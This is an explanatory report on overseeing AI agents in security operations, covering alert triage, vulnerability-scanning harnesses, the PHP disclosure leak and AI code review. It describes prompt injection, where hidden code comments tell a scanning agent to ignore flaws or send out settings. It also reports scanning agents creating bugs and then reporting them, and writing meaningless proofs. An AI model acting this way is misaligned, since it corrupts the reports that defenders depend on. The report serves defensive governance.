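# Governing AI Agents in Cyber Defence: Oversight of Vulnerability Scanning, Code Review and Incident Response

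## Security operations and the AI agents now used in them

Cyber defence protects an organisation's computers, software and data from people who want to steal, alter or disable them. Much of the work is repairing weaknesses before attackers find them, and detecting and stopping attackers who get in anyway. Specialists have long used automatic tools for both jobs. Since 2023 they have also begun to use AI agents, systems in which a language model chooses and carries out steps with software tools to reach a goal. A defensive agent is an AI agent that an organisation uses to protect its own systems.

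Larger organisations usually have a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches the organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Feizi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes the usual four tiers. Tier 1 analysts, often junior, sort the incoming alerts. Tier 2 analysts investigate the serious ones. Tier 3 analysts handle major incidents and search for intruders that no alert has detected, and a Tier 4 manager coordinates the rest. The developers who write and repair the organisation's own code typically work in a separate department.

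### From a flaw to a released fix

Suppose customers upload pictures to a company's website, and the program that reads the pictures uses a length given inside each file without checking it. An attacker who supplies a false length can make the program overrun its memory and perhaps run the attacker's commands.

A code scanner may catch the mistake. Static scanners parse the source code and look for known patterns of error; dynamic scanners run the program and record how it behaves. Either kind produces a finding, usually one among a great many, and somebody has to decide whether it is real and how soon to deal with it. Security staff call this triage. Czarniak (2026), in *Demystifying AI Exploits*, a guide from Google's security consultancy Mandiant, offers a sample formula for ranking findings:

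Score = 0.20 × severity + 0.40 × asset + 0.40 × threat

Each term runs from 0 to 100. Severity is the flaw's rating on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard scale from 0 to 10, multiplied by ten. The asset term is 100 for an internet-facing system that holds customer data and 25 for an internal one that holds nothing sensitive. The threat term is 100 if relevant attackers already exploit the flaw, 75 if a working demonstration exists, and 25 if an attack is theoretical and very complex. After weighting, a picture-reading flaw with a rating of 7.5 and a public demonstration, in an internet-facing system that holds customer data, would score 15 for severity, 40 for the asset and 30 for the threat, a total of 85. The same flaw in an internal tool with no sensitive data would score 55 and could wait longer. The weights are a matter of judgement, and Czarniak expects each organisation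 to set its own.

An engineer or an agent then writes a proof of exploit, which is a script meant to trigger the suspected flaw, and runs it in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems. Memory errors are easy to confirm this way because the script should crash the program. Czarniak recommends discarding any agent-generated finding whose script fails. An engineer reviews the remaining findings, since a script can succeed against code that no real attacker could reach.

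The repair starts as a pull request, a proposed code change that waits for review before anyone merges it into the main code. The CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery) pipeline, a series of automated steps that test, build and release code, runs the company's existing tests to check whether the fix has broken anything else. Czarniak would also rerun the proof of exploit against the repaired program. If the attack worked before and now fails, the fix probably works. A human engineer reads the change and merges it, and the pipeline releases the new version to the production systems, the live systems that customers or the business depend on. If the new version causes problems there, the team rolls back to the old one.

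All this assumes the company owns the code. For software it has bought, it must wait for the supplier's patch and then install it on every affected machine.

### From an alert to recovery

Now suppose that an employee of the same company installs malware disguised as a browser update. Endpoint detection and response software, which runs on individual laptops and servers and watches for suspicious behaviour, raises an alert that goes to the SIEM (security information and event management) platform. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) describes a SIEM as software that collects log data from across a network into one place and applies rules to it to look for unusual activity. Alerts from these two systems start most of a SOC's work. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), 86% of the security staff surveyed said that endpoint alerts trigger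 a response from their team, 78% named automated SIEM alerts and 77% named reports from users.

A Tier 1 analyst checks whether the alert is a false positive, a harmless event that the software wrongly flagged as a threat. If the threat looks real, a Tier 2 analyst works out how far the intruder has got by checking which accounts have signed in from the laptop, which servers they reached, and whether the same file is on other machines. The team then contains the attack by disconnecting the laptop from the network and disabling the employee's account. After that, it removes the malware and any hidden way back in, restores damaged systems, and reviews what went wrong.

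Recovery from ransomware, in which attackers lock up a victim's data for money, has become harder. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports that ransomware groups delete backups and attack the systems that manage user accounts, so that the victim has nothing to restore from. Mandiant advises keeping a separate recovery environment that survives even if the attacker takes over the whole production network.

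Some incident response happens without an analyst. A security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platform runs playbooks, which are fixed responses that staff write in advance. A playbook might disconnect any laptop where endpoint software finds a known type of malware, then open a ticket for an analyst.

### How an agent differs from a playbook

A playbook does the same thing every time its conditions hold. An agent works in a loop. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) breaks this loop down into observing the current state, choosing an action, carrying it out and reasoning over the result before the next step. With the fake browser update, an agent might begin by reading the alert and querying the SIEM for the employee's recent sign-ins. If one of them came from an unfamiliar country, it might check the file server's logs. If the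 laptop belonged to a developer who tests unusual programs all day, it might look up the team's notes and suggest closing the alert. Agents are attractive because nobody has to write those branches beforehand, whereas a playbook covers only the situations its author foresaw.

Agents are less predictable than playbooks. A language model produces its output by calculating probabilities, so an agent may handle the same alert differently on two occasions. It may query a different log first, read different evidence and reach a different verdict. Staff can test a playbook by running each of its branches, but testing an agent gives them something closer to a success rate, which holds only for cases similar to the ones they tried.

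Playbooks also do damage. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a SOAR platform acting against normal network activity may significantly disrupt services. But the team can find the faulty rule and permanently fix it. For reasons like this, Czarniak limits agents in incident response to speeding up triage and recommending policies, and leaves containment to pre-tested playbooks. SC Media, in an account favourable to Google's security products, describes containment by agents as the next step, with analysts supervising high-impact decisions. Mandiant belongs to Google, so both positions appear in a single company's public advice.

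### Why organisations are adopting agents now

The figure that advocates of automation cite most comes from Mandiant's annual review of its investigations, *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which estimates that the mean time-to-exploit in 2025 was minus seven days. Time-to-exploit is the number of days from a patch's release to the first known attack on the flaw it fixes, so a negative mean indicates that the first attack came, on average, before the patch. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and minus one in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

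The number is a mean, so it does not show how often attacks came before the patch. Three flaws with times of plus ten, plus five and minus thirty-six also average minus seven, although two of the three attacks came after the patch. An earlier breakdown suggests that early attacks are the common case, at least among flaws that get attacked. According to matthewnichols (2024), in *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends*, a post on Google's security forum, Mandiant studied 138 exploited flaws disclosed in 2023, and attackers had used 97 of them as zero-days, before a patch was available. Such counts also leave out most flaws. The security vendor Rapid7, in its *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026), counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, double the year before but only 0.8% of those disclosed.

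The figure of minus seven days implies that faster patching cannot prevent the earliest attacks, because no patch exists yet. Defenders can instead try to find the flaw first, which is possible in their own code, or catch the intruder quickly. Patching still protects against later attackers. Help Net Security reports that when attackers targeted Microsoft's SharePoint software in 2025, at least two groups struck before the patches were released and three more struck afterwards.

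Organisations patch slowly. Verizon, the telecommunications company, analysed more than 22,000 breaches for its 2026 report. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* reports that attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 31% of the breaches where the entry point was known, up from 20% a year earlier. The median time to fix a flaw on the US government's list of those known to be under attack rose from 32 days to 43, and organisations fully fixed only 26% of such flaws, down from 38%. The workload also grew. Security Point Break (2026) puts Verizon's count of vulnerability instances at 527 million, up from 296 million the year before.

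Attackers' use of AI does not explain these numbers. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* notes that Verizon's data predates the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws, and Kutscher attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 to ordinary human and systemic failures. Both data sets end in 2025, so they do not show how much AI has sped up attackers since then.

Criminal groups often divide the labour, with one breaking in and then handing its access to another that steals data or demands a ransom. Mandiant also found that the median time to that hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, which is too short for any analyst to finish triage. Mandiant explains that the first group now installs the second group's tools during the break-in and the second group uses them on its own timetable, so the damage may start later. A minor-looking malware alert,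 like the one on the employee's laptop, may therefore be the only warning before a serious attack, and the SOC should deal with it while the trouble is still confined to one machine.

SOCs struggle to do that for every alert. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* works through the arithmetic for a mid-sized organisation with 4,500 alerts a day. Ten minutes on each comes to 750 hours, or nearly 94 analysts working full days without a break. How typical 4,500 is remains unclear, because most counts come from companies that sell a remedy:

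| Reported by | Survey paid for or run by | Alerts per day | Share left uninvestigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIO Dive | Crogl, which sells AI agents | 4,330 (average) | 63% |
| Techzine | Vectra AI | 2,992, down from 3,832 in 2024 | 63% |
| Kohgadai (2026), in *State of AI in the SOC 2026* | Prophet Security | about 100 (median), near 1,000 (mean) | not given |

At ten minutes each, the median of 100 alerts in the last row would occupy only about two analysts. The argument that agents are the only way to keep up is therefore strong for the largest organisations but much weaker for an ordinary one, which may still want agents for nights and weekends or because it cannot hire.

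Security teams use AI widely, but most have not integrated it deeply into their work. In Crowley's survey of 444 practitioners, 79% used AI or machine-learning tools in the SOC, but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) found that 78% of practitioners' organisations used AI in their security strategy, up from 50% in 2025. Of those users, 27% described the deployment as mature and 7% as fully autonomous with very little oversight, the latter being roughly one in twenty of all organisations surveyed. Automated incident response was among the uses that 39% reported. Over the same year, the share of practitioners who saw significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats rose from 45% to 63%. Bromiley works for Prophet Security and the survey had a commercial sponsor, which makes the rise in reported shortcomings more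 credible than it would otherwise be. Neither survey separates agents from chatbots or older pattern-recognition software, so the share of organisations with true defensive agents must be lower than these totals, by an unknown amount.

### Useful access and harmful access

An agent that investigates alerts needs to read logs, emails and account records. One that repairs code needs to read the source and propose changes, and one that contains attacks needs permission to disconnect machines and block people's access. The permission that lets an agent disconnect an infected laptop will also let it disconnect a healthy payment server if it misreads the evidence. Security engineers use the term "blast radius" for how much harm can result when one agent, account or component fails or an attacker takes control of it.

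Attackers can try to take over an agent through prompt injection, which means planting text in material the agent will read in the hope that it will follow the text as an instruction. Czarniak gives the example of an attacker who hides a comment in source code, or in a component from another supplier, instructing a scanning agent to ignore vulnerabilities or send out the program's settings, which can include passwords. Defensive agents cannot easily avoid such text because their work is largely reading material that attackers may have written, such as suspicious emails and the contents of malware.

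The traditional remedy is least privilege, which means giving a user or an agent only the access its task requires. For an agent that fixes code, Czarniak recommends credentials that expire quickly and work only on the part of the code under review, so that a hijacked agent cannot alter anything else. The principle is harder to apply to an investigation, where nobody knows at the outset which records will matter. Denying an agent access to the sign-in logs limits the harm it can do with them, but also prevents it from checking whether the intruder has moved on to a second account.

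How much access an agent should have depends on its job. Nie and colleagues point out that an agent that summarises alerts carries a very different risk from one that patches production code or changes who can access a system. They reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers on agents that do security work, published between January 2023 and March 2026. They conclude that researchers have built agents that can act, but not yet agents with bounded authority or with behaviour that an auditor could check.

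## Scanning for vulnerabilities and confirming what is found

A scanning agent can do most of its work on copies of an organisation's code, so it needs less access to live systems than an agent that stops attacks from spreading. But it reports many more suspected vulnerabilities than engineers have time to check, and the correct reports are useful to attackers until someone repairs the code.

OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook* describes how to set up a Defense Factory, its name for a standing operation in which agents use a company's existing security tools to find, confirm and repair flaws. OpenAI runs one on its own systems and offers a related product, Codex Security. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes a similar system in more detail. A harness is the ordinary software that directs the agents. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects other companies' websites,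 used its system to scan 128 repositories, each of which holds one project's code and its history.

### Scope, inventory and threat model

Before a scan starts, someone with authority over the systems should put in writing which repositories and test servers the agent may examine, which methods it may use and who can stop it. OpenAI's *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak* advises scanning only code that the user owns or has permission to assess. Written authorisation has practical as well as legal uses. Many cloud and AI providers block or slow automated attacks, even when a customer is testing its own systems, so Czarniak recommends agreeing the tests with them beforehand. The document can also set how far an agent may trace a flaw into other code. When Cloudflare's agents find a flaw in a shared component, other agents trace it into the repositories that use the component and start new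 searches there, possibly in code whose owners do not know about the scan.

The next step is to make an inventory of what the organisation runs. OpenAI's agents compare cloud records, deployment settings and ownership data, and link each address that outsiders can reach to the code behind it and the team responsible. Because a deep scan of everything would be slow and expensive, Google Cloud's *Vulnerability management with AI* recommends first ranking repositories by risk. The riskiest code is code that outsiders can obtain, that runs with high privileges, that handles sensitive data, or that is written in a language such as C, in which a programming mistake can corrupt the program's memory. Google also suggests asking whether an old component can be retired instead of scanned.

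A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they can already reach and what they must not be able to do. Without one, agents report trivial findings, such as that a user with write permission for a database can write to it. Cloudflare has agents draft the threat model. Three of them map the code's structure, and they can add attack types specific to that repository to a standard list of about ten.

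Czarniak wants people to do this work. Source code rarely records why a system is the way it is, and the company documents that might explain it are often out of date. An agent may notice that an internal service is badly configured, but a person is more likely to ask why the service can read so much of the database. Cloudflare's agents consult the company's wiki and tickets at a later stage, but Czarniak distrusts documents of that kind. A reasonable compromise is for an agent to write the draft and someone who knows the business to correct it.

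### How the agents search

Cloudflare began with one agent following about 450 lines of instructions. It found real bugs, but after an hour or so it filled its context window, the amount of text a language model can consider at once, and lost track of flaws it had already found. Cloudflare then divided the search among agents that each look for one type of attack and use less than a quarter of their context window. A database stores results as they arrive, so a crash loses only the task in progress. Another agent looks for combinations of code area and attack type that the others have barely searched, and queues more searches there.

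The searching agents also build small pieces of the program and try to crash them in a sandbox. Cloudflare credits the sandbox with the biggest improvement in the quality of its findings.

Dividing the code can lead a model to report flaws that do not exist. Czarniak gives the example of a program that receives dangerous input at line 10 and cleans it at line 500. A model that sees only the first part, or gives too little weight to the second, will wrongly report a flaw. Czarniak would use conventional scanners for routine rules and save agents for high-risk code. Cloudflare gave its agents access to a conventional scanner, Semgrep, but they never used it in a month of runs. This does not show whether the scanner would have helped.

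### Crashes and business rules

How well an agent can confirm a suspected flaw depends on the type of flaw. Memory errors, like the earlier one in the picture-reading program, have a clear test because the program either crashes or does not. Czarniak calls this a binary oracle, where an oracle is any way of deciding whether a test has succeeded.

Other flaws depend on what the business intended. Suppose an agent signs in to a test copy of a hospital's records system as a receptionist and opens a patient's blood results. The software has worked normally. Receptionists may need those results to book follow-up appointments, or the hospital may reserve them for clinical staff. If the rule appears nowhere in the code, the agent cannot tell from the code whether this access is a flaw. Czarniak says such cases need an architectural oracle, meaning knowledge of the business and of which parts of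 the system should trust each other.

When an attack on a business rule produces no clear result, the agent again cannot tell whether the flaw is imaginary or the attack was badly made. A malformed request might also crash an unrelated background process, which the agent could report as a success. One remedy is for the hospital to write its rules as tests, such as one checking that a receptionist's account cannot open blood results. Confirming a flaw is then almost as mechanical as detecting a crash, but somebody has to know the rules and keep the tests up to date.

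This distinction matters when judging what scanning agents have achieved. The best-known flaws that researchers found with AI in PHP in 2026 were memory errors, for which there is a clear test. Finding them is impressive, but it is weak evidence that agents can find mistakes in controlling who may see which record.

### What a proof of exploit leaves open

Even a clear test can mislead if the agent writes it. Cloudflare's agents sometimes edited the program to create a bug and then reported the bug. They also wrote tests that proved nothing, such as one showing that a function for running commands runs commands. Cloudflare now requires an agent to name the attacker and the boundary that the attack crosses before it can file a finding. Cloudflare also runs the proof against an untouched copy of the code, and ordinary software checks that the files the agent cites exist. A separate agent, which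 cannot file findings of its own, then tries to disprove the claim. If it fails, a different language model judges the claim.

The share of findings that Cloudflare rejected at the first check has fallen from 40% to 11%. Cloudflare attributes this to giving its agents better background information. A more lenient check would also lower the share, so the fall does not prove that the findings have improved.

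A valid proof of a bug may still concern code that no attacker can reach. For example, a program may contain an old file-import function that nothing calls any more. An agent can call the function directly in a sandbox and crash it with a damaged file. The bug is real, but nothing an outsider sends to the live service reaches that function. Czarniak describes a related case in which an attack works only for someone who is already an administrator, and gains that person nothing further. An engineer therefore has to trace how an outsider could reach the flaw before deciding how much it matters.

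Whether a flaw is reachable can also depend on the machine. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a memory error in Java's decoder for Base64, a common way of writing data as text. The flaw affects only certain recent Intel and AMD processors, and appears only after a busy server has switched to a faster version of the decoder. Researchers at the security company Upwind found that this switch took about 10,000 decodes. A company could run the same version of Java on ARM processors and be safe from the flaw. An agent that tried the attack on an idle test copy would see no crash and might wrongly dismiss a serious flaw.

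Czarniak's rule of discarding any finding whose script fails would lose such a flaw. In *The defender's window is closing*, OpenAI describes keeping disproved and inconclusive results with the finding, and separating flaws that did not reproduce from tests that never ran properly. This is safer, although it leaves a backlog that somebody must revisit. Google Cloud says that if proving a flaw would take longer than making a low-risk fix, the team should skip the proof and make the fix.

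### Duplicates and owners

Several agents searching the same code will report the same mistake in different words. Cloudflare had 13,841 findings in a shared pool, which makes about 96 million possible pairs, too many for a language model to check for duplicates. Ordinary software therefore shortlists findings that mention the same files, functions or unusual terms, and an agent considers whether one fix would close several of them. This process merged 5,442 findings, or 39% of the pool. OpenAI classed 37% of its own findings as duplicates, and stopped sending findings to its teams until it had improved the sorting.

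Each remaining finding needs an owner who can fix it. OpenAI's agents use service and ownership records to assign findings to teams, and people handle the unclear cases. Teams accepted 90.6% of the assignments. OpenAI also warns against treating assignment as acknowledgement, since a ticket can reach the right team without anyone reading it.

### Volume scanned and flaws confirmed

Published figures for volume are very large, while those for confirmed flaws are smaller and harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) gives totals for Codex Security from its launch in March 2026 to late June. The other rows cover Cloudflare's scans and OpenAI's search of its own systems, which involved more than 250 people.

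| Programme | Scale | Results after some form of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Codex Security, from OpenAI | More than 30 million code changes in more than 30,000 codebases | People marked over 70,000 findings as fixed; software judged over 500,000 fixed |
| OpenAI's own systems, from OpenAI | More than 100 service areas | Agents reproduced 19.5% of findings in a running program |
| Cloudflare | 128 repositories and 20,799 raw candidates | 12,057 candidates survived validation |

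The 70,000 findings that people marked as fixed are the most reliable result for Codex Security. OpenAI gives no error rate for the software that assessed the other 500,000, and neither figure measures how many findings users rejected as wrong.

OpenAI gives percentages for its own systems but no total. Agents reproduced 19.5% of findings, but the other 80.5% are not necessarily false, because missing components prevented some tests from running. OpenAI also reports a false-positive rate of 0.81% after this testing. If that rate holds elsewhere, engineers could trust almost every finding that reaches them. However, the rate presumably covers only the findings that passed the testing, and OpenAI does not explain how it identified the false ones.

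At Cloudflare, 58% of raw candidates survived, although agents rather than people made most of those decisions. Cloudflare then added findings from another harness, merged duplicates and set aside 1,154 that were low-risk or belonged to the wrong repository, which left 7,245 for its engineers. 7,245 divided by 20,799 is not a success rate, because the shared pool covers 145 repositories and includes the other harness's findings. Most of the remaining bugs are not urgent. In Cloudflare's example of a standard repository with 30,000 lines of code, 100 candidates become 80 distinct bugs, of which about ten are serious and exploitable.

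### When a scan finds nothing

None of these figures includes the flaws that agents missed. Cloudflare declines to estimate a miss rate because nobody has a complete list of the bugs in its code. But it found that a single run of its original agent caught only about half of the bugs that several runs caught together, and mostly the simpler ones. Repeat runs of the newer system still find new bugs.

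Some scans report no findings because of a technical failure. An AI provider's error message can arrive as ordinary text, and a harness that doesn't check for this will record the empty run as completed. Cloudflare treats any searching agent that finishes with no findings as suspect and runs it again. A scan that runs correctly can also miss flaws. Czarniak warns that an agent is likely to overlook a flaw that depends on a technique that was rare in its model's training data.

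PHP, a programming language that many websites use, illustrates why a clean report from any one auditor gives little assurance. Several companies examined it with AI tools in the summer of 2026 and found two critical flaws. On 19 November, a month after fixing those, the PHP Foundation patched 18 more, seven of them critical, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026). All 18 needed unusual settings, and earlier auditors may already have known of some. But Depthfirst, which had not featured in the earlier discoveries, found one of the critical flaws with its own AI models.

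A useful scan report states which code the agents covered, which types of attack they tried and which tests they could not run. OpenAI includes such coverage among the measures it suggests for a first project.

### Deciding what to fix first

Czarniak's sample risk score counts the asset and the threat twice as heavily as severity, so a less severe flaw can rank above a more severe one. For example, a flaw with a severity rating of 6.5 out of 10 may rank higher because it is on an internet-facing system with customer data and relevant attackers are already using it. A flaw rated 9.8 may rank lower because it is on an internal system with no sensitive data and exploitation is only theoretical.

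Internal flaw: 0.20 × 98 + 0.40 × 25 + 0.40 × 25 = 39.6

Exposed flaw: 0.20 × 65 + 0.40 × 100 + 0.40 × 100 = 93

A team that sorted by severity alone would fix the internal flaw first. With a combined score, the order depends on the weights chosen. If severity has weight *w* and the other two terms share the rest, the internal flaw scores 25 + 73*w* and the exposed flaw scores 100 − 35*w*. The internal flaw ranks first only when *w* is above about 0.69. Few organisations would weight severity that heavily, so the order of these two is fairly secure, but a modest change of weights could reverse a closer pair.

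Choosing the inputs also takes judgement. Czarniak gives a threat score of 75 to any class of flaw that AI agents can easily exploit, even if nobody has published a demonstration. If the internal flaw belonged to such a class, it would score 59.6 instead of 39.6. More fundamentally, Google Cloud points out that AI models can combine several flaws into one attack. A formula that scores each flaw separately may give a low priority to the internal flaw that an intruder needs for the second step.

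### Limits on the scan itself

Proofs of exploit are attacks, so agents should run them on test copies. Czarniak recommends filling the copies with synthetic data (invented records that resemble real ones) so that a mistake cannot expose a customer's details. OpenAI creates a new environment for each run and discards it afterwards, which stops one test from affecting the next.

A test copy is only useful if it behaves like the original. Cloudflare's agents can request what they lack, such as production settings or a different operating system, and have filed 25,472 such requests. Granting these requests makes the tests more realistic but also gives the agents more information about the live system. Someone should decide which production settings an agent needs and remove any passwords from those settings before copying them.

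Scans also need limits on time and money. An agent that cannot prove a suspicion may keep rewriting a failing script indefinitely, so Czarniak sets a maximum running time and number of attempts. Cloudflare caps the number of tasks for each repository. Even so, its longest scan took just over 14 hours, and it uses large scans for periodic sweeps instead of checking every pull request. Codex Security lets users set an estimated cost limit, but OpenAI cautions that this is not a hard cap. Codex Security scans on an engineer's own computer also do not pause for approval. They run with that engineer's permissions, so OpenAI advises removing unrelated credentials first.

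### Keeping unpatched findings secret

A confirmed finding with a working proof is close to a finished attack. Cloudflare attaches a proof to every confirmed finding and keeps thousands of findings in one system, so an intruder who got in would gain far more than from any single flaw. OpenAI advises users to store scan reports privately. It also points out that anyone who can see a pull request can see the findings Codex Security posts there, which on a public project means everyone. Czarniak recommends contracts that forbid the AI provider from retaining the code or the findings. Inside the organisation, only the people who confirm, fix or release need the details.

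Secrecy is harder when the flaw is in software that thousands of organisations use. The maintainers usually agree an embargo, during which a limited group prepares the fix and keeps quiet until everyone can install it. The embargo on the two critical PHP flaws failed in October 2026. The flaws could let an outsider run commands on a web server without signing in, according to PHP's *News Archive* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* reports that about 70% of websites whose server-side language is known use PHP.

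Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that the PHP Foundation saw signs of one flaw in 2024. Work on a fix stalled because each option risked breaking other software and nobody had shown that an attacker could use the flaw to take over a server. In August 2026 the security firm Calif showed that this was possible, after a review that used AI. The Foundation then made the fix its priority and planned to release it at 14:00 UTC on 22 October.

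Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) recounts the events from the Foundation's statement. At about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the flaws' reference numbers began to spread online. At 19:30, the Foundation announced that it would release the fix a day early. Half an hour later, Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working, and copies circulated after the firm deleted it. At 07:41 the next morning, more than six hours before the new release time, the software supplier Chainguard published builds that contained the fix. Attackers could then compare the repaired program with the old one to see what had changed.

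One of the first leaks was an innocent mistake. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* reports that a consultant posted the reference numbers after hearing about them from a contact. The contact had said there was no embargo, because her own source had told her so. Security teams can use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels, to show who may know a piece of information. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* notes that the protocol has no legal force. The labels also don't help if people leave them off when they pass the information on.

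Capable AI models make even a vague hint about a flaw dangerous. *The Hackening* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, as saying that the company first learned only that something was coming in PHP. That night, he says, its own harness found the same flaw when told simply to look for bad vulnerabilities in PHP. Lorenc was defending the early release, and most attackers probably lack such a well-prepared system. But if his account is right, naming the affected product may be enough to let others find the flaw.

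The leak clearly caused harm. Amazon's decoy servers recorded several attempted exploits from about 02:00 on 21 October, 12 hours before the official release, and Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the final ten hours. Many organisations took websites offline because they could not yet patch them. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* names London's Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and the Australian Signals Directorate, whose advice on the flaws was on the website it took offline. Some of the danger predated the leak. Amazon had recorded one attempt on 17 October, three days before the reference numbers spread, and does not know how that attacker learned of the flaw.

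Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted. Early evidence suggested that it had. SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no widespread exploitation by 26 October, and ITPro reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins after about three weeks. Lee, in *PHP vulnerabilities*, regards the affair as a victory for defenders, who used AI to find a flaw more than a decade old before criminals did. But Cybernews' later article, *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026), reports that suspected China-linked hackers used the flaws to breach a network affiliated with the US government, and that more than half of over 50 million exposed servers remained unpatched in mid-November. Some of the damage would have happened without a leak, since attackers can study any fix once it is public. The precautions may also partly explain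 why there were few early break-ins, so the low number does not show that they were unnecessary.

On 17 November, details of another Calif discovery, the Java flaw, leaked before the planned date. Calif said it would publish early, and Oracle and the OpenJDK project released fixes that afternoon. An organisation that holds an unpatched finding should prepare for a leak by having a tested fix ready as soon as it can and deciding in advance who may order an early release.

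## Reviewing code and approving fixes

A hurried fix can leave part of the flaw in place or break something else, so it needs review before release. New code needs review too, and AI agents now write it faster than people can read it. Some companies therefore have other agents do much of the reviewing, and a few let agents approve changes on their own.

### A pull request at Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, has published its process in some detail in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, by Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer.

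Suppose an engineer asks Claude to build a page where customers can download their invoices. A common mistake on such pages is to check that the visitor has signed in, but not that the invoice is theirs. A customer could then download another customer's invoice by changing the invoice number in the web address.

The first safeguard applies while Claude writes the code. Instruction files in the codebase set out secure coding practices, which might include checking who owns a record before displaying it. When an agent finds a new type of bug, the team updates the relevant file so that later code avoids it. A security plugin also has Claude review its own work as it goes and suggest corrections in the same session. Some of Anthropic's customers make this early review compulsory, while Anthropic's own compulsory check comes after the pull request opens.

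Several review agents then examine the change. Each covers a narrow subject in its own context window and can look up past incidents. An agent that reports a bug must also write a proof that the bug is real. Conventional static scanners post their results on the same pull request. Another round of tests checks rules that must always hold, such as one user never being able to read another's data, and triggers extra manual reviews. Such a test could catch the invoice mistake even if every agent missed it, provided the test covered the new page.

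Anthropic sorts its codebase into tiers by risk and reserves human review for regulated or critical code. Some entire codebases always require a person's approval. Elsewhere, Claude can review and merge a change, and people later check a sample of those decisions. New review agents start in shadow mode, a trial in which their decisions do not take effect without a person. Clinton does not give the criteria for the tiers or the share of code in each, so outsiders cannot tell how much of Anthropic's code reaches production without human review.

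### Separate reviewers and shared blind spots

Clinton prefers several narrow agents to one agent with a very long list of instructions. Each can handle one subject, and if one makes a mistake or an attacker takes it over, another may detect the problem. Clinton also says that separate agents "do not share biases and blindspots", but offers no data, and the claim is probably too strong when all the agents run on Claude.

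Giving the reviewer a separate context removes some errors. The agent that wrote the invoice page has its earlier reasoning in its context window, and if it wrongly assumed that another function checks ownership, it may repeat the assumption when it reviews its own work. A reviewer that starts with only the code has to work out for itself whether that check exists. But two copies of one model have the same training, so if one copy does not recognise a type of flaw, the other often will not either.

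The difference this makes can be large. Suppose that three agents all look for access flaws and each misses 30% of them. If their misses were independent, all three would overlook the same flaw only 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). Now suppose instead that the model never recognises 20% of the flaws, and that each agent independently misses one in eight of the rest. Each agent still misses 30% overall, but the chance that all three miss a flaw is much higher:

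0.20 + 0.80 × (1/8)³ ≈ 0.20

Adding more agents that use the same model would never bring this below 20%.

A bug in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, suggests that such blind spots exist. The bug arose where three parts of the system met. Anthropic reports that it got past multiple human and automated reviews and several kinds of test, and that the team then needed more than a week to find the cause. When the company later reran its review tool on the changes responsible, with access to all the relevant repositories, the newer model Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This is a single case, but a larger team of reviewers running on Opus 4.6 might well have missed the bug too. Anthropic is now giving its reviewers access to additional repositories.

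Narrow roles can also leave flaws undetected. GoDaddy, which registers internet domain names, sets strict boundaries between its review agents so that they do not produce duplicate or conflicting findings. But if only one agent covers access to records, no other agent looks for the flaws it misses. GoDaddy pairs each reviewer with a second agent that challenges its findings. This removes false alarms but does not catch flaws that the first agent never reported.

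Using a different model for the second opinion, as Cloudflare does when it validates scan findings, should make it less likely that both models make the same mistakes. They may still share some weaknesses if they learned from much the same public code. Conventional scanners and fixed tests fail for different reasons than language models do, so they are worth keeping even if they find fewer bugs.

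### What Anthropic's figures measure

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. This figure doesn't measure how carefully anyone read the code or how many flaws it contained. It helps explain why review became a bottleneck, since the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If engineers had kept spending the same number of hours on review, they would have had an eighth as much time for each line.

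Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) announced the company's review tool to customers. The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% before the company adopted the tool to 54% afterwards. At that time the tool could only comment, and people still approved every change. The rise shows that more pull requests get a serious reading, but it doesn't measure how many bugs were prevented. Some of the extra comments may also reflect extra bugs, because the code was changing during this period and many Anthropic staff believe that Claude's code was still worse than human code in late 2025.

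Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect. That is encouraging if they assessed most of the findings, but an engineer who ignores a finding may not bother to mark it. GoDaddy warns that developers who dismiss three findings as noise start to dismiss every finding.

The tool is also expensive. In March 2026 an average review took about 20 minutes and cost $15 to $25, so a company reviewing 300 pull requests a day would have paid $4,500 to $7,500 daily. Clinton expects the price of each review to fall but the total bill to rise with the volume of code.

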